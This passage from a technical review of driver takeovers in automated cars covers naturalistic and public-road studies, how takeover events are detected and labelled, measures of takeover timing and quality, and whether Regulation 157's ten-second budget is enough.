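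On a test track, researchers can stage a hazard for people driving a real car, but the drivers know that the researchers have planned something. In *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, Russell, Blanco and colleagues (2018) argue for studying drivers off the track because track tests cannot show which other activities people choose while a system is driving, or how often and for how long they do them.

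### Public-road pilots: L3Pilot

*Assessing user behaviour and acceptance in real-world automated driving* (Louw, Merat and colleagues, 2020) describes L3Pilot's plans for about 100 prototype vehicles and 1,000 participants at 13 sites, with separate functions for motorways, traffic jams, city streets and parking. The project first listed research questions without regard to method, then rated each for importance and feasibility, and kept those that scored well on both.

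The project planned to study how drivers respond when they have to retake control by combining vehicle data, video, questionnaires, interviews or focus groups, simulators and hidden-driver cars. Vehicle data would give takeover times and accelerations. Trained raters would watch the video and score each takeover from 1 (harmless) to 10 (uncontrollable), considering missed glances, unused indicators and the driver's visible emotions. Where site rules allowed, ordinary drivers would rate the situation on the same scale straight afterwards, so the project could compare the two sets of scores.

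The biggest difficulty was that, for safety and legal reasons, professional or specially trained drivers operated most of the cars. They understood the system far better than a customer would, and the rules barred them from doing anything else while it drove. Video of them therefore can't show what owners would do in that time. At some sites, members of the public rode only as passengers.

Where ordinary people did drive, a safety driver rode along to intervene in dangerous situations. Louw and colleagues point out that people perform worse on some tasks when an experimenter is watching. A safety driver also cuts short the events that matter most. If the participant is slow and the safety driver brakes, nobody will know whether the participant would have braked in time. These cases need their own label, because counting them as failures would overstate the danger and leaving them out would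 understate it.

The prototypes differed between sites, and developers could update them during the tests. An apparent difference between German and Swedish drivers, for example, might be due to different versions of the software. The project planned to analyse each type of participant separately, which is sound but leaves small groups, with fewer than 100 answers to some questions. A survey of about 24,000 drivers was meant to compensate, but it can measure attitudes to level 3 driving and not takeovers.

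### Naturalistic studies by NHTSA and MIT

No level 3 car was on sale when NHTSA commissioned its first study of people using combined steering and speed control in daily life, so the study used level 2 cars. Russell and colleagues lent ten cars, two of each of five models, to 120 drivers for four weeks each between September 2016 and December 2017. The drivers covered 216,585 miles, about a third of them with both functions active.

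The cars issued 449 requests to intervene. Four of the five models issued a request when they had not detected hands on the wheel, and the fifth did so when it was leaving its lane. In 331 cases, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel. In 95 of the other 118, the driver reacted within five seconds, taking 0.94 seconds on average. A reaction could be glancing at the instrument panel, starting to move a hand towards the wheel or starting to brake.

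That average excludes the 23 cases with no reaction in the five-second window. Counting each of them as five seconds, the minimum possible, raises the mean to about 1.7 seconds. The fastest recorded reaction took 0.03 seconds, which is too quick to notice the request and respond, so that driver was presumably already moving.

Video also kept Russell and colleagues from wrongly concluding that drivers learn to respond faster. Drivers seemed to get significantly faster at returning a hand to the wheel over the four weeks, but the whole trend came from four requests in the first week. The video showed that drivers had deliberately kept their hands off during those requests to see what the car would do, which a log of response times alone would not have shown. Once the team removed those four requests, the improvement disappeared.

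The study recorded only five minor crashes and 66 near-crashes, none of which involved a request to intervene. With 449 requests in total, the true rate of such events could still be as high as about one in 150 requests. The drivers were aged 25 to 54, drove at least 60 miles each weekday and had fairly clean records, so the study left out the youngest and oldest drivers and many of the riskiest ones. It also encouraged motorway driving, because drivers earned more for covering over 1,200 miles and could use toll lanes free of charge.

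MIT's naturalistic study has recorded more than 750,000 miles of driving. *Takeover Context Matters* (Yang, McKerral and colleagues, 2023) covers eight men driving Cadillacs with Super Cruise and eight men driving Teslas with Autopilot, both level 2 systems. Over 678 hours of driving, the Cadillac drivers made 214 takeovers and the Tesla drivers made 525. Software grouped the takeovers by how the car moved in the next ten seconds.

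In the largest group, which held about two-thirds of the Super Cruise takeovers, the car was at motorway speed and hardly changed speed or direction. In another group, drivers braked hard, but many of them were about to leave the motorway. When drivers left the motorway after a Super Cruise takeover, they did so 14.5 seconds later on average in the braking group and 30.1 seconds later in the largest group. Hard braking is weak evidence of a bad takeover unless the record also shows where the car was going. The group of evasive manoeuvres after Super Cruise consisted of seven takeovers by three men, too few to support any general claim.

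### From raw recordings to labelled events

#### Instruments and clocks

Cameras in the NHTSA cars filmed the road ahead and behind, the driver's face, hands and lap, the footwell, and the instrument cluster. Researchers often can't read every signal on a manufacturer's network, so the team trained software to recognise the dashboard icons and work out from them whether the system was on.

The MIT analysis estimated the distance to the car in front from how much of the centre of the picture other vehicles filled. The measure is crude because a lorry fills more of the picture than a small car at the same distance.

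Instruments also record at different rates. Yang and colleagues had vehicle data 30 times a second but road type and speed limit only once a second, so they averaged the vehicle data over each second. The averaged data can show that a car was on a motorway, but not whether the driver braked before or after the system switched off. Some data may also be missing. Two Cadillac drivers had no location data, so analyses that needed it could use only 140 of the 214 Super Cruise takeovers.

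#### Finding the events

There is too much video for people to watch it all, so software has to find the takeovers first, and the number it finds depends on the rule it uses. *ADAS-TO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a public collection of level 2 takeovers. In its first release, a takeover counted if the system had been on for at least one second and then stayed off for at least one second. The MIT analysis required ten seconds on and ten seconds off. If a driver took over and switched the system back on after eight seconds, the takeover would count in ADAS-TO but not in the MIT data, so their rates of takeovers per hour are not comparable.

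Russell and colleagues looked for crashes and near-crashes by using software to flag hard braking, lane departures and sharp turning, then having people check each flagged event on video. This works well for violent events, but it can miss a driver who drifts slowly towards the back of a lorry while looking at a phone, then eases off in time.

#### Labelling and agreement

Trained annotators in the NHTSA study examined the ten seconds before each sampled event and the five seconds after. They worked shifts of at most six hours, because attention fades, and couldn't bring their phones, to prevent footage from leaking.

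Annotators disagree, and researchers should measure by how much. In an audit of 325 ADAS-TO clips, a second, blind labelling matched the first in 79.4% of cases, according to Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*. That sounds high, but two people who label at random will also agree some of the time, especially if most clips belong to a few categories. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

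kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The audit's kappa of 0.53 implies that chance alone would have produced about 56% agreement, and that the labels achieved only about half of the possible improvement on chance. The research team did the audit itself and did not record who labelled each clip, so the same person may have labelled some clips twice, which would tend to inflate agreement.

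#### Consent and privacy

Participants in the NHTSA study signed a consent form, and only they could drive the car. But the microphone recorded continuously and would also have picked up passengers. Talking to a passenger was the most common activity besides driving that annotators saw. It isn't clear that a driver's consent covers passengers.

Researchers can reduce the intrusion by recording less detail. Large and colleagues noted only which device a participant was using, so they recorded "phone" but not whether the person was texting. Bazilinskyy and colleagues transcribed their recordings on a local computer and removed names before giving the text to a language model for analysis. Each step has a drawback. For example, the label "phone" doesn't distinguish glancing at the time from being absorbed in an argument by text message.

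### ADAS-TO and what happens around a level 2 takeover

The November 2026 release of ADAS-TO contains 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. Each clip lasts 20 seconds and is centered on the moment the assistance disengaged. Most of the data come from drivers who had fitted their cars with a device running openpilot, an open-source driver assistance program. The program either drove the car or recorded while the factory system drove. Factory systems account for about two-thirds of the clips. The clips include road video, speed, pedals, steering, system status and the vehicle ahead, but no video of the driver.

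Most takeovers were unrelated to danger. In about 60% of clips, the driver was turning, changing lanes or stopping for something like a red light. Wang and Zhou removed these clips and kept 6,206 reviewed events in which the car continued in its lane or behind another vehicle.

#### Who acted first

In 65.6% of the reviewed takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the assistance disengaged. The median lead was only 0.08 seconds, or two metres of travel at 25 m/s.

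This finding partly reflects how the cars work, because pressing the brake usually switches off the assistance, so the press has to come first. It doesn't mean two-thirds of drivers struggled against a system that was still driving.

The order is also hard to establish for any single event. In the March 2026 release, 61.7% of the clips had signals sampled ten times a second, too slow to reliably order events 0.08 seconds apart. If the November release has a similar mix, the percentage is a rough guide. Wang and Zhou caution that small differences depend on signal timing and processing.

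#### Why the margin often shrank after disengagement

Wang and Zhou then looked at 2,031 events in which the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance disengaged. In 78.5% of them, the lowest time to collision in the five seconds after disengagement was below the lowest in the five seconds before. The share was 78.4% in the 994 events where the sensors tracked the same vehicle throughout. For takeovers involving braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

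A good takeover can also produce this pattern, so it is not necessarily evidence that drivers made things worse. For example, a car travelling at 25 m/s, 40 metres behind a slower vehicle and closing at 5 m/s, has a time to collision of eight seconds when the driver takes over. If the driver starts braking at 2 m/s² half a second later, the gap has by then shrunk to 37.5 metres and time to collision to 7.5 seconds. Time to collision then rises, and the gap never falls below about 31 metres. This safe and fairly prompt response would still count among the 78.5%.

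Whoever is in control, time to collision keeps falling until the car's deceleration relative to the vehicle ahead exceeds the closing speed squared divided by the gap, which is only about 0.7 m/s² in the example. The data also can't show what would have happened if the assistance had stayed on. The finding is best read as a reason to keep recording after control has passed, since the lowest margin often comes later.

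How quickly drivers resolved these situations is less certain. Wang and Zhou estimate that within five seconds, 75.5% had either stopped closing on the vehicle ahead or regained their earlier time to collision. But they observed this directly in only 1,021 of the 2,031 events. In another 772, that vehicle disappeared from the record, perhaps because it changed lanes or the sensor failed. The estimate assumes that those events would have turned out like the rest. Without that assumption, the true figure could be from about 50% to 90%.

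The reviewers also examined 749 takeovers with signs of danger, such as very hard braking or a car close to the lane edge. In the most common situation, which made up 43% of these takeovers, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. In about 30% of those cases, the vehicle visible on the video was missing from the recorded sensor data, appeared there late or did not match it.

#### A model of how drivers brake

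Wang and Zhou also fitted a model to 822 takeovers in which the driver went on following the same vehicle for at least five seconds. Its main ingredient is looming, which is closing speed divided by gap, or the inverse of time to collision. Leaving aside a delay of about a third of a second, the fitted rule is:

braking = 3.21 × speed^0.74 × gap^−0.22 × looming

With speeds in metres per second and the gap in metres, the model gives braking of about 1.9 m/s² for the car in the example. If looming doubles at the same speed and gap, so does the braking. When Wang and Zhou tested the model on drivers it had not been fitted to, and supplied the future movement of the vehicle ahead, its typical error in the gap over five seconds was 1.34 metres.

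They used the model to test whether drivers take over when the assistance lets the gap close faster than a human would, and drivers do seem to. For each extra 0.01 per second of looming beyond the model's prediction, the odds of disengagement in the next quarter of a second were about 20% higher. But the measure adds little to forecasts of takeovers. The score for distinguishing moments that led to a takeover from those that didn't rose only from 0.756 to 0.765, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

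#### Who is in the data

People who install open-source driving software in their own cars are unlikely to be typical drivers. Their contributions are also uneven. In the March release, ten of the 327 drivers supplied 40.4% of the clips, while the median driver supplied 15. Wang and Zhou allow for this imbalance by treating the driver as the unit when they calculate uncertainty and by testing their models on drivers left out of the fitting. This keeps a few prolific contributors from making the results look more certain than they are, but it doesn't make the sample representative of drivers in general.

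### How far level 2 data apply to level 3

Level 2 drivers usually take over without a request, so there is no takeover time to measure from the request. Wang and Zhou measure from disengagement instead, which comes at the end of the driver's decision to act, so their 0.08 seconds can't be compared with a takeover time of several seconds from a level 3 study. The NHTSA study did include requests, but most were only to put hands on the wheel. A driver could comply by touching the wheel, whereas a level 3 driver has to take over the whole driving task.

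Attention differs even more. When drivers in the NHTSA study were doing something else with both functions active, they looked away from the road 13.2% of the time. In the level 3 simulator study, drivers looked away more than 80% of the time by Friday. The exact difference means little because one figure comes from real roads and the other from a simulator, but one would expect a large gap, since level 3 allows drivers to take their attention off the road and level 2 does not.

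Level 2 drivers also choose when to take over. A driver who brakes because a queue is forming ahead has already seen it, whereas a level 3 driver may learn of the queue from the takeover request and then have to find it. Most of the drivers described by the ADAS-TO braking model were already supervising the road, so the model is better treated as a best case for someone who has just looked up from a film.

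The physics of closing on another vehicle should carry over, as should the methods for detecting, synchronising and labelling events. The rest needs data from production level 3 cars, with recordings that start well before each takeover request and run for at least 15 seconds after the driver takes over. Routine requests would accumulate quickly. A hundred commuters who each left the motorway twice a day would produce about 4,000 requests in 20 working days. Urgent requests would remain rare, so researchers will still need simulators and test tracks to study them.

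## Scoring a takeover by timing and quality

Researchers score a recorded takeover by how soon the driver acted and how well the driver then handled the car. Drivers often score well on one measure and poorly on the other. For example, a driver who swerves within a second may cause a crash that a driver who first looks around for four seconds would have avoided.

### The example log, scored

In the example log, a car travelling at 25 m/s issues a takeover request 250 metres from an obstacle, and the driver begins braking at 3 m/s² after 5.0 seconds.

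| Measure | How to calculate it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first glance | Request to first gaze on the road | 0.9 s |
| Hands-on time | Request to hands on the wheel | 2.1 s |
| Time to first input | Request to first steering or pedal input | 3.4 s |
| Deactivation time | Request to logged deactivation | 3.6 s |
| Braking time | Request to start of braking | 5.0 s |
| Time to stable control | Request to start of steady manual driving | Not reached by 13.3 s |
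| Time to collision when braking starts | Gap ÷ closing speed = 125 ÷ 25 | 5.0 s |
| Minimum time to collision | Lowest value during the takeover | 3.7 s |
| Required deceleration when braking starts | *v*² ÷ 2*d* = 25² ÷ (2 × 125) | 2.5 m/s² |
| Peak deceleration | Highest value during the takeover | 3.0 m/s² |
| Stopping margin | Gap left at standstill | 21 m |
| Lane deviation | Greatest distance from the lane centre | No data |

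#### Takeover time and stable control

A paper could use "takeover time" for any of the measures in the first five rows. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found two common interpretations of ISO's definition, which is the time from the request to the start of manual driving. Some researchers measure to the first sign of physical readiness, such as hands on the wheel. Others measure to the first conscious input, usually a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed by more than 10%.

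Under the first definition, the example driver took 2.1 seconds. Under the second, the driver took 3.4 seconds if the steering input exceeded 2 degrees and 5.0 seconds if it was smaller. The choice of definition can change the result by 2.9 seconds, about twice the largest average effect researchers have found for any feature of the warning, the driver or the situation.

Stable control is harder to define. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* uses "stabilization" for the phase in which the driver resolves the situation that led to the request and continues driving manually. The example driver has stopped in a live lane behind an obstacle, so that phase isn't over at 13.3 seconds. For a car that keeps moving, a workable rule is to count control as stable from the start of the first period of, say, ten seconds in which speed, steering and lane position all stay within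 the driver's normal range. The paper also cites an experiment in which some drivers pressed the brake and then did nothing more to prevent a collision. Those drivers would have an ordinary takeover time but no stabilisation time.

#### Time to collision and required deceleration

A car that slows from speed *v* at a constant rate *a* travels *v*²/2*a* before it stops. Setting that distance equal to the gap *d* gives the required deceleration, *v*²/2*d*, which is the gentlest constant braking that avoids a stationary obstacle. If the obstacle is a vehicle moving at a steady speed, the closing speed replaces *v*.

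The next table shows how quickly the task gets harder if the example driver brakes later.

| Braking starts | Gap | Time to collision | Required deceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 s | 125 m | 5.0 s | 2.5 m/s² |
| 6.0 s | 100 m | 4.0 s | 3.1 m/s² |
| 7.0 s | 75 m | 3.0 s | 4.2 m/s² |
| 7.5 s | 62.5 m | 2.5 s | 5.0 m/s² |
| 8.0 s | 50 m | 2.0 s | 6.25 m/s² |
| 9.0 s | 25 m | 1.0 s | 12.5 m/s² |

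Time to collision falls by one second every second, but required deceleration doubles between 5.0 and 7.5 seconds and more than doubles again by 9.0 seconds, when it exceeds what ordinary tyres can deliver. At 7.5 seconds, the collision risk becomes "imminent" under the United Nations text of Regulation 157, which means that braking at less than 5 m/s² can no longer prevent the collision.

For a stationary obstacle, the required deceleration equals speed divided by twice the time to collision. With five seconds to collision, a driver needs to brake at 2.5 m/s² at 90 km/h and 3.6 m/s² at 130 km/h. Researchers who compare times to collision across speeds without allowing for this will rate takeovers at high speed as safer than they were.

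The two measures also reach their worst values at different moments. Required deceleration peaks when braking starts, because from then on the driver brakes harder than necessary. Time to collision keeps falling for another 4.6 seconds and reaches its minimum 9.6 seconds after the request, which is six seconds after deactivation. In the level 2 takeovers that Wang and Zhou analysed, the minimum came about 1.2 seconds after deactivation.

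A more serious flaw of minimum time to collision is that it rewards hard braking. If the example driver had braked at 6 m/s² instead of 3, the minimum would have been 5.0 seconds instead of 3.7. But suppose a lorry is following 37.5 metres behind at the same speed, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 m/s². The lorry needs 100 metres to stop. It has about 142 metres if the car brakes at 3 m/s², but only about 90 if the car brakes at 6 m/s², so it hits the car. A score for takeover quality should therefore include the smallest margin behind the car as well as in front.

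#### Acceleration and lane position

Peak acceleration should be calculated as the square root of longitudinal² + lateral², because either component alone can understate how hard the manoeuvre was. A driver who brakes at 3 m/s² while turning hard enough to produce 3 m/s² sideways has a combined acceleration of 4.2 m/s².

Researchers usually report lane deviation as a maximum or as a standard deviation, which measures weaving. If a car is 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.3 and 0 metres from the lane centre in five samples, its maximum deviation is 0.6 metres and its standard deviation is 0.22 metres. A car that stays 0.6 metres off centre has the same maximum but a standard deviation of zero, although it spends far longer close to traffic in the next lane. A deliberate lane change also raises both measures, even though it may be the best response to an obstacle, so they suit takeovers in which the driver meant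 to stay in lane.

#### Rating scales

Ratings can cover things that no formula does, such as a missed mirror check. Trained raters use L3Pilot's ten-point scale to score takeover performance, which takes more labour than using a formula.

Drivers can also rate their own takeovers, but these ratings need careful interpretation. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) asked drivers in a simulator how satisfied they were with each takeover. The more satisfied drivers tended to be confident and comfortable with risk, and to check their mirrors briefly. A carmaker that tuned its system for driver satisfaction could therefore encourage superficial checks.

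The review by Liang and colleagues proposes a single score that combines driving data with drivers' own ratings. This is convenient for comparing designs, but the score's weights would determine how much comfort can make up for danger. A takeover that ends in a collision or forces another driver into an evasive manoeuvre should count as a failure, however well it scores otherwise.

### What lengthens or shortens takeover time

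In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 520 mean takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. Only five of the studies used a real car. To isolate causes, the team compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment.

| Change | Average effect on mean takeover time |
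|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Task with a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Surrounding traffic | +0.49 s |
| Visual task, hands free | +0.29 s |
| Driver can anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
| Some request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a purely visual request | −1.41 s |

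The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and sound or vibration each come from five or fewer studies. In a statistical model of all 520 means, Zhang and colleagues found that each factor multiplies takeover time rather than adding to it. Their baseline is 2.15 seconds, for an urgent level 3 takeover with an audible request and a hands-free visual task. A handheld device multiplies that by 1.26 and low urgency by 1.59, so a driver with a phone in hand and no pressing hazard would take about 4.3 seconds.

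#### Time budget

Drivers take longer to respond when they have more time, mostly because they don't need to hurry. Zhang and colleagues distinguish the ability to respond quickly from the motivation to do so. A driver with plenty of time may check the mirrors and adjust the seat before steering. The extra 1.35 seconds therefore does not indicate worse performance, and a manufacturer that cut the time budget to get faster responses would make the handover more dangerous.

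#### Secondary tasks

Holding an object delays a takeover more than looking away from the road does, because putting down a phone and moving both arms to the wheel takes longer than noticing and understanding the warning. *Overall effects of non-driving related activities' characteristics on takeover performance*, another meta-analysis, found longer takeover times after activities that occupy the hands, block the view of the road or differ greatly from driving.

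Regulation 157 requires the car to suspend films and other entertainment on its own displays as soon as it issues a takeover request. The car can't suspend a phone or a paperback, so the rule doesn't cover handheld tasks, which delay takeover the most. Zhang and colleagues conclude that drivers should not use handheld devices where urgent takeovers are possible.

*Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time*, a meta-analysis of 42 papers, classifies tasks by their visual, auditory, motor and mental demands. A log could record these four demands instead of a coarse label such as "phone".

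#### Warning type

Sound and vibration work better than a purely visual request, but pooled estimates of how much any warning helps differ widely. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, a newer review of 51 studies, found that alerts reduced takeover time by 64.7%, whereas the 0.58-second reduction that Zhang and colleagues found is only about a fifth of their average takeover time. Neither percentage is safe to apply to a particular car. The newer review also associates heavier traffic with shorter takeover times, while Zhang and colleagues associate it with longer ones. Traffic can make a situation more urgent, which speeds drivers up, and more complicated, which slows them down, so the direction of the effect may depend on which scenarios the researchers chose.

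In the newer review, head-up displays, which project information into the driver's view of the road, were associated with a 14.8% reduction in takeover time. For a takeover time of 2.7 seconds, that is 0.4 seconds, or ten metres at 25 m/s.

#### Fatigue and sleep

Real sleep probably adds more than the extra 1.19 seconds found for closed eyes, since a person can close their eyes on request and stay alert. Liang and colleagues distinguish drowsiness, a strong tendency to fall asleep, from fatigue, which can come from hard mental work or long, monotonous monitoring. An eyelid camera is better suited to detecting drowsiness than fatigue.

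Researchers who study sleeping drivers give them much more time to take over. In the simulator experiment in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, drivers lay back at 45 degrees. When a request came, the seat raised them upright, and they had 30 seconds before the car came to a standstill. That is three times the 10 seconds a car must normally wait under Regulation 157 before starting its stopping manoeuvre.

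#### Practice

Drivers responded about a second faster to their second takeover request than to their first. Because 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under several conditions, the published averages describe drivers who had some practice and knew that another request was coming. Owners will also get practice, but mainly with routine requests at the end of a motorway, and it is much less certain that this will help in their first real emergency.

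Age had no consistent effect. Older participants may have compensated by getting less absorbed in their tasks, and few studies included anyone over 80.

### When a fast response is a bad one

Short takeover times are often a sign of danger, because drivers respond fastest when a collision is close. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which drivers under short time budgets or heavy mental load responded quickly but braked or steered violently.

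A driver who steers promptly and then freezes may also be worse protected than one who never responds, because steering can deactivate the system. While the system is active, Regulation 157 requires it to perform an emergency manoeuvre if a collision becomes imminent, which in the example would happen at 7.5 seconds if nobody had braked by then. But the driver's steering deactivated the system at 3.6 seconds, so it was no longer required to stop the car. The regulation doesn't allow that deactivation to switch off separate functions such as automatic emergency braking.

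The 2025 simulator study may help explain why takeover speed and quality don't always match. Liang and colleagues had 57 people each take over nine times. Each request to take over came seven seconds before the car would have hit a crash scene ahead. The team varied the traffic and gave drivers memory tasks of differing difficulty, then compared how well situation awareness and spare capacity predicted each measure of performance. Spare capacity is how capable a driver feels minus how demanding the task seems.

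Adding situation awareness to basic facts about the driver reduced the prediction error by 9.2% for how soon the driver pressed the mode button. Adding spare capacity instead made no significant difference. For peak deceleration, adding spare capacity reduced the error by 13.1%, while adding situation awareness made no significant difference. Neither helped predict minimum time to collision.

So a monitor that confirms that the driver is alert may predict a prompt response without predicting a smooth one. The evidence for spare capacity is weaker than it looks, though, because drivers rated their own capability after each takeover, and those who had just braked hard may have felt less capable as a result. Even the best predictions of peak deceleration were typically off by about 2.9 m/s², almost as much as the full braking in the example log.

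### Slow responders

The average takeover time is a poor guide to how many drivers will need longer than a time budget allows. In Eriksson and Stanton's (2017) *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, 26 people drove in a simulator and took over without time pressure, after either monitoring the system or reading a newspaper. Reading made responses slower and more variable. According to Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over at a simulated 70 mph. The car would travel 59 metres before the fastest driver took over and about 800 metres before the slowest did.

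The range shows how long drivers can take to respond to routine requests. A car that starts its stopping manoeuvre whenever a request goes unanswered for ten seconds would begin to stop on the motorway if the driver took longer than that to finish reading a paragraph. The range doesn't show that urgent requests need a budget of 26 seconds, because the slowest driver might well have responded sooner in an emergency. The University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) recommended that designers consider the whole range of times.

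Some researchers still mistake the average takeover time for a safe minimum. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes 2.72 seconds as generally considered the minimum time a driver needs to take over safely. That number is the mean from Zhang and colleagues, who warn that their analysis can't establish a safe budget, and a large share of drivers took longer. The paper's point about its road tests of two cars is sounder. When the cars left their lane, the takeover requests came only about half a second beforehand, which is too late for almost anyone.

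Across studies, a higher mean takeover time usually goes with a wider spread, but there are exceptions. In results by Yoon and colleagues that the 2026 review reproduces, drivers on the phone took an average of 2.49 seconds after a vibration (standard deviation 1.35) and 2.56 seconds after a visual warning (standard deviation 1.10). If the times follow a lognormal distribution, a right-skewed curve common for response times, about 1.1% of drivers would need more than seven seconds after the vibration, nearly three times the 0.4% after the visual warning, despite the vibration's lower average. These percentages extrapolate from a modest experiment, and no smooth curve accounts for a driver who is asleep.

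#### Missed requests

Leaving out drivers who never respond makes this worse. Zhang and colleagues note that the mean takeover times they collected are too low because they exclude these drivers.

Suppose that 95 of 100 drivers respond to a warning after three seconds on average, and five don't respond within ten. A louder warning gets four of those five to respond after eight seconds. If researchers leave out missed requests, the average rises from 3.0 to 3.2 seconds, which makes the louder warning look worse. Counting each missed request as ten seconds gives the louder warning the lower average, 3.27 seconds against 3.35, but ten seconds is only a lower limit on how long those drivers would take. A better measure is the share of drivers who have responded by each second, which reaches 95% with the first warning and 99% with the louder one, and doesn't require researchers to assign a time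 to missed requests.

Studies also exclude some takeovers for reasons that should be counted separately. In the 2025 simulator study, Liang and colleagues excluded 16 of the 513 takeovers because participants either took control before the request or forgot to press the mode button. A driver who acts early may have spotted the hazard unaided, whereas one who forgets the button may believe they are driving when the system still is. On a real road, that confusion would be among the most important failures to record.

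### Whether ten seconds is enough

Under Regulation 157, the car must wait at least ten seconds after the takeover request before it begins its stopping manoeuvre, except in a severe failure. This rule doesn't guarantee ten seconds before a hazard, though people often describe it as a ten-second time budget.

For an event that the system knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit, the driver gets more time. The request must come early enough for the car to wait ten seconds and then complete the stopping manoeuvre before the event. At 130 km/h, the car covers 361 metres in ten seconds and another 163 metres while slowing at 4 m/s², the most deceleration the manoeuvre should normally use. The request must therefore come at least 524 metres ahead, which is 14.5 seconds at 130 km/h. For an unexpected event, the system must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem, and the driver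 gets whatever time is left.

Even ten seconds gives the driver less leeway at higher speeds. To avoid a stationary obstacle by braking at no more than 5 m/s², the driver must start while the time to collision, in seconds, is at least a tenth of the speed in metres per second.

| Speed | Last moment to start braking, with a 10 s budget |
|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 8.3 s |
| 90 km/h | 7.5 s |
| 130 km/h | 6.4 s |

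Most awake drivers would manage this. In a ten-second test by Melcher and colleagues, which the 2026 review lists, takeover times at 100 km/h ran from 1.4 to 6.7 seconds. At 130 km/h, the slowest driver would have acted slightly too late to avoid a crash with moderate braking, though harder braking could still have prevented one. But takeover time ends at the driver's first input, which may not be the right one. The example driver steered at 3.4 seconds and didn't brake until 1.6 seconds later. With the same delay, a driver who first acted at 6.7 seconds would brake at 8.3, when a car at 130 km/h would have to decelerate at more than 10 m/s² to stop in time.

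In the road research that Bazilinskyy and colleagues reviewed, drivers' gaze took 15 seconds or more to recover, which is also longer than ten seconds. Ten seconds is clearly too short for someone who has been asleep in a reclined seat.

Zhang and colleagues cite one earlier review that judged less than seven seconds insufficient for a fully distracted driver, and another that considered ten seconds adequate. In the examples that Liang and colleagues tabulate, researchers suggest five to 15 seconds. Those suggestions are hard to trust because in eight of the 11 examples, the researchers recommended the longest time budget they had tested, or a longer one. They had shown that more time was better, but had not found the point at which extra time stops helping.

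More time seems to help within the usual range. Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022) reached this conclusion in *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses*, and several of the simulator studies had similar results. So ten seconds is a reasonable minimum for drivers who are awake and upright, provided the system can stop the car without them.

### Fixed or adaptive time budgets

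Liang and colleagues argue that no fixed budget can suit every driver and situation. They propose an adaptive one:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer covers prediction errors and gives the driver time to complete the manoeuvre. The averages calculated from the tabulated studies are 2.65 seconds for takeover time and 6.00 seconds for the buffer, for a total of 8.65 seconds. These averages are biased towards the longest budget tested, so they don't establish the best buffer.

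The formula is also slightly circular, since a longer budget lengthens the takeover time that the system has to predict, but the effect is small enough to correct. In one of the tabulated studies, by Wu and colleagues, mean takeover time rose from 2.07 seconds with a three-second budget to 3.47 seconds with an 11-second budget, which is about 0.175 seconds for each extra second of budget. A system that added a six-second buffer to 2.07 seconds would give drivers 8.1 seconds. Allowing for their slower response to the longer budget raises that to about 9.1 seconds.

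Prediction is the harder problem. The best model in the 2025 simulator study predicted takeover time with a typical error of 1.1 seconds, which a six-second buffer could absorb, but it used drivers' glances after the request and questionnaires they filled in after the takeover. Neither is available when a car has to decide how early to warn the driver. The predictions would also have to be accurate for the slowest drivers, and a model with a small typical error can still badly underestimate their takeover times.

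Too long a budget may also be a problem. Liang and colleagues describe an inverted U, in which performance and comfort improve with more time and then slowly decline. Drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Nobody has yet measured where the decline begins, and it probably varies a lot. In one study that the review cites, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15.

An approval authority can test a fixed time budget with a stopwatch, drivers can learn what to expect, and investigators can compare one handover with another. A fixed budget also doesn't depend on software correctly judging that a driver can respond quickly. If an adaptive system could give less than ten seconds to drivers it considered alert, those it misjudged would get less time than they needed.

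The disagreement matters less than it seems, because a system can choose the time budget only when it has enough warning. If a map shows where the motorway ends, the system can easily give a driver holding a laptop 30 seconds. When an obstacle appears, the time budget is the detection distance divided by the speed. Ten seconds at 130 km/h requires reliable detection at 361 metres, and predictions about the driver cannot extend a sensor's range. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend longer-range sensors and communication between vehicles.

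Regulation 157, however, allows the system to reduce speed while it waits for the driver. If the example car had slowed at 1 m/s² from the moment of the request, it would have taken 13.8 seconds to reach the obstacle instead of ten. A driver who braked at 8.0 seconds would then have needed to decelerate at 1.8 m/s² instead of 6.25. The extra 3.8 seconds is larger than any effect in the table of effects on takeover time, and it doesn't depend on the driver.

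The best rule is therefore probably a fixed minimum warning time, which the system may lengthen but never shorten, combined with early, gentle slowing for hazards in the car's path. A car that varies the warning time should record the takeover time it predicted, the buffer it added and the time it had available. Without those three values, an investigator who finds an eight-second warning can't tell whether the software misjudged the driver or the sensors detected the obstacle late.

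## Users and remote staff at levels 4 and 5

A level 4 car can stop safely without anyone's help, so nobody has to respond to a takeover request. Data about people still matter because people can make the car less safe. For example, an occupant may take the wheel while drunk, a passenger may step out into traffic, or a remote worker may tell the car to go when it should wait.

In a private level 4 car with a steering wheel, the occupant may choose to drive. Passengers in a driverless taxi can give commands but can't drive. Remote staff may help either kind of vehicle without ever speaking to the people on board.

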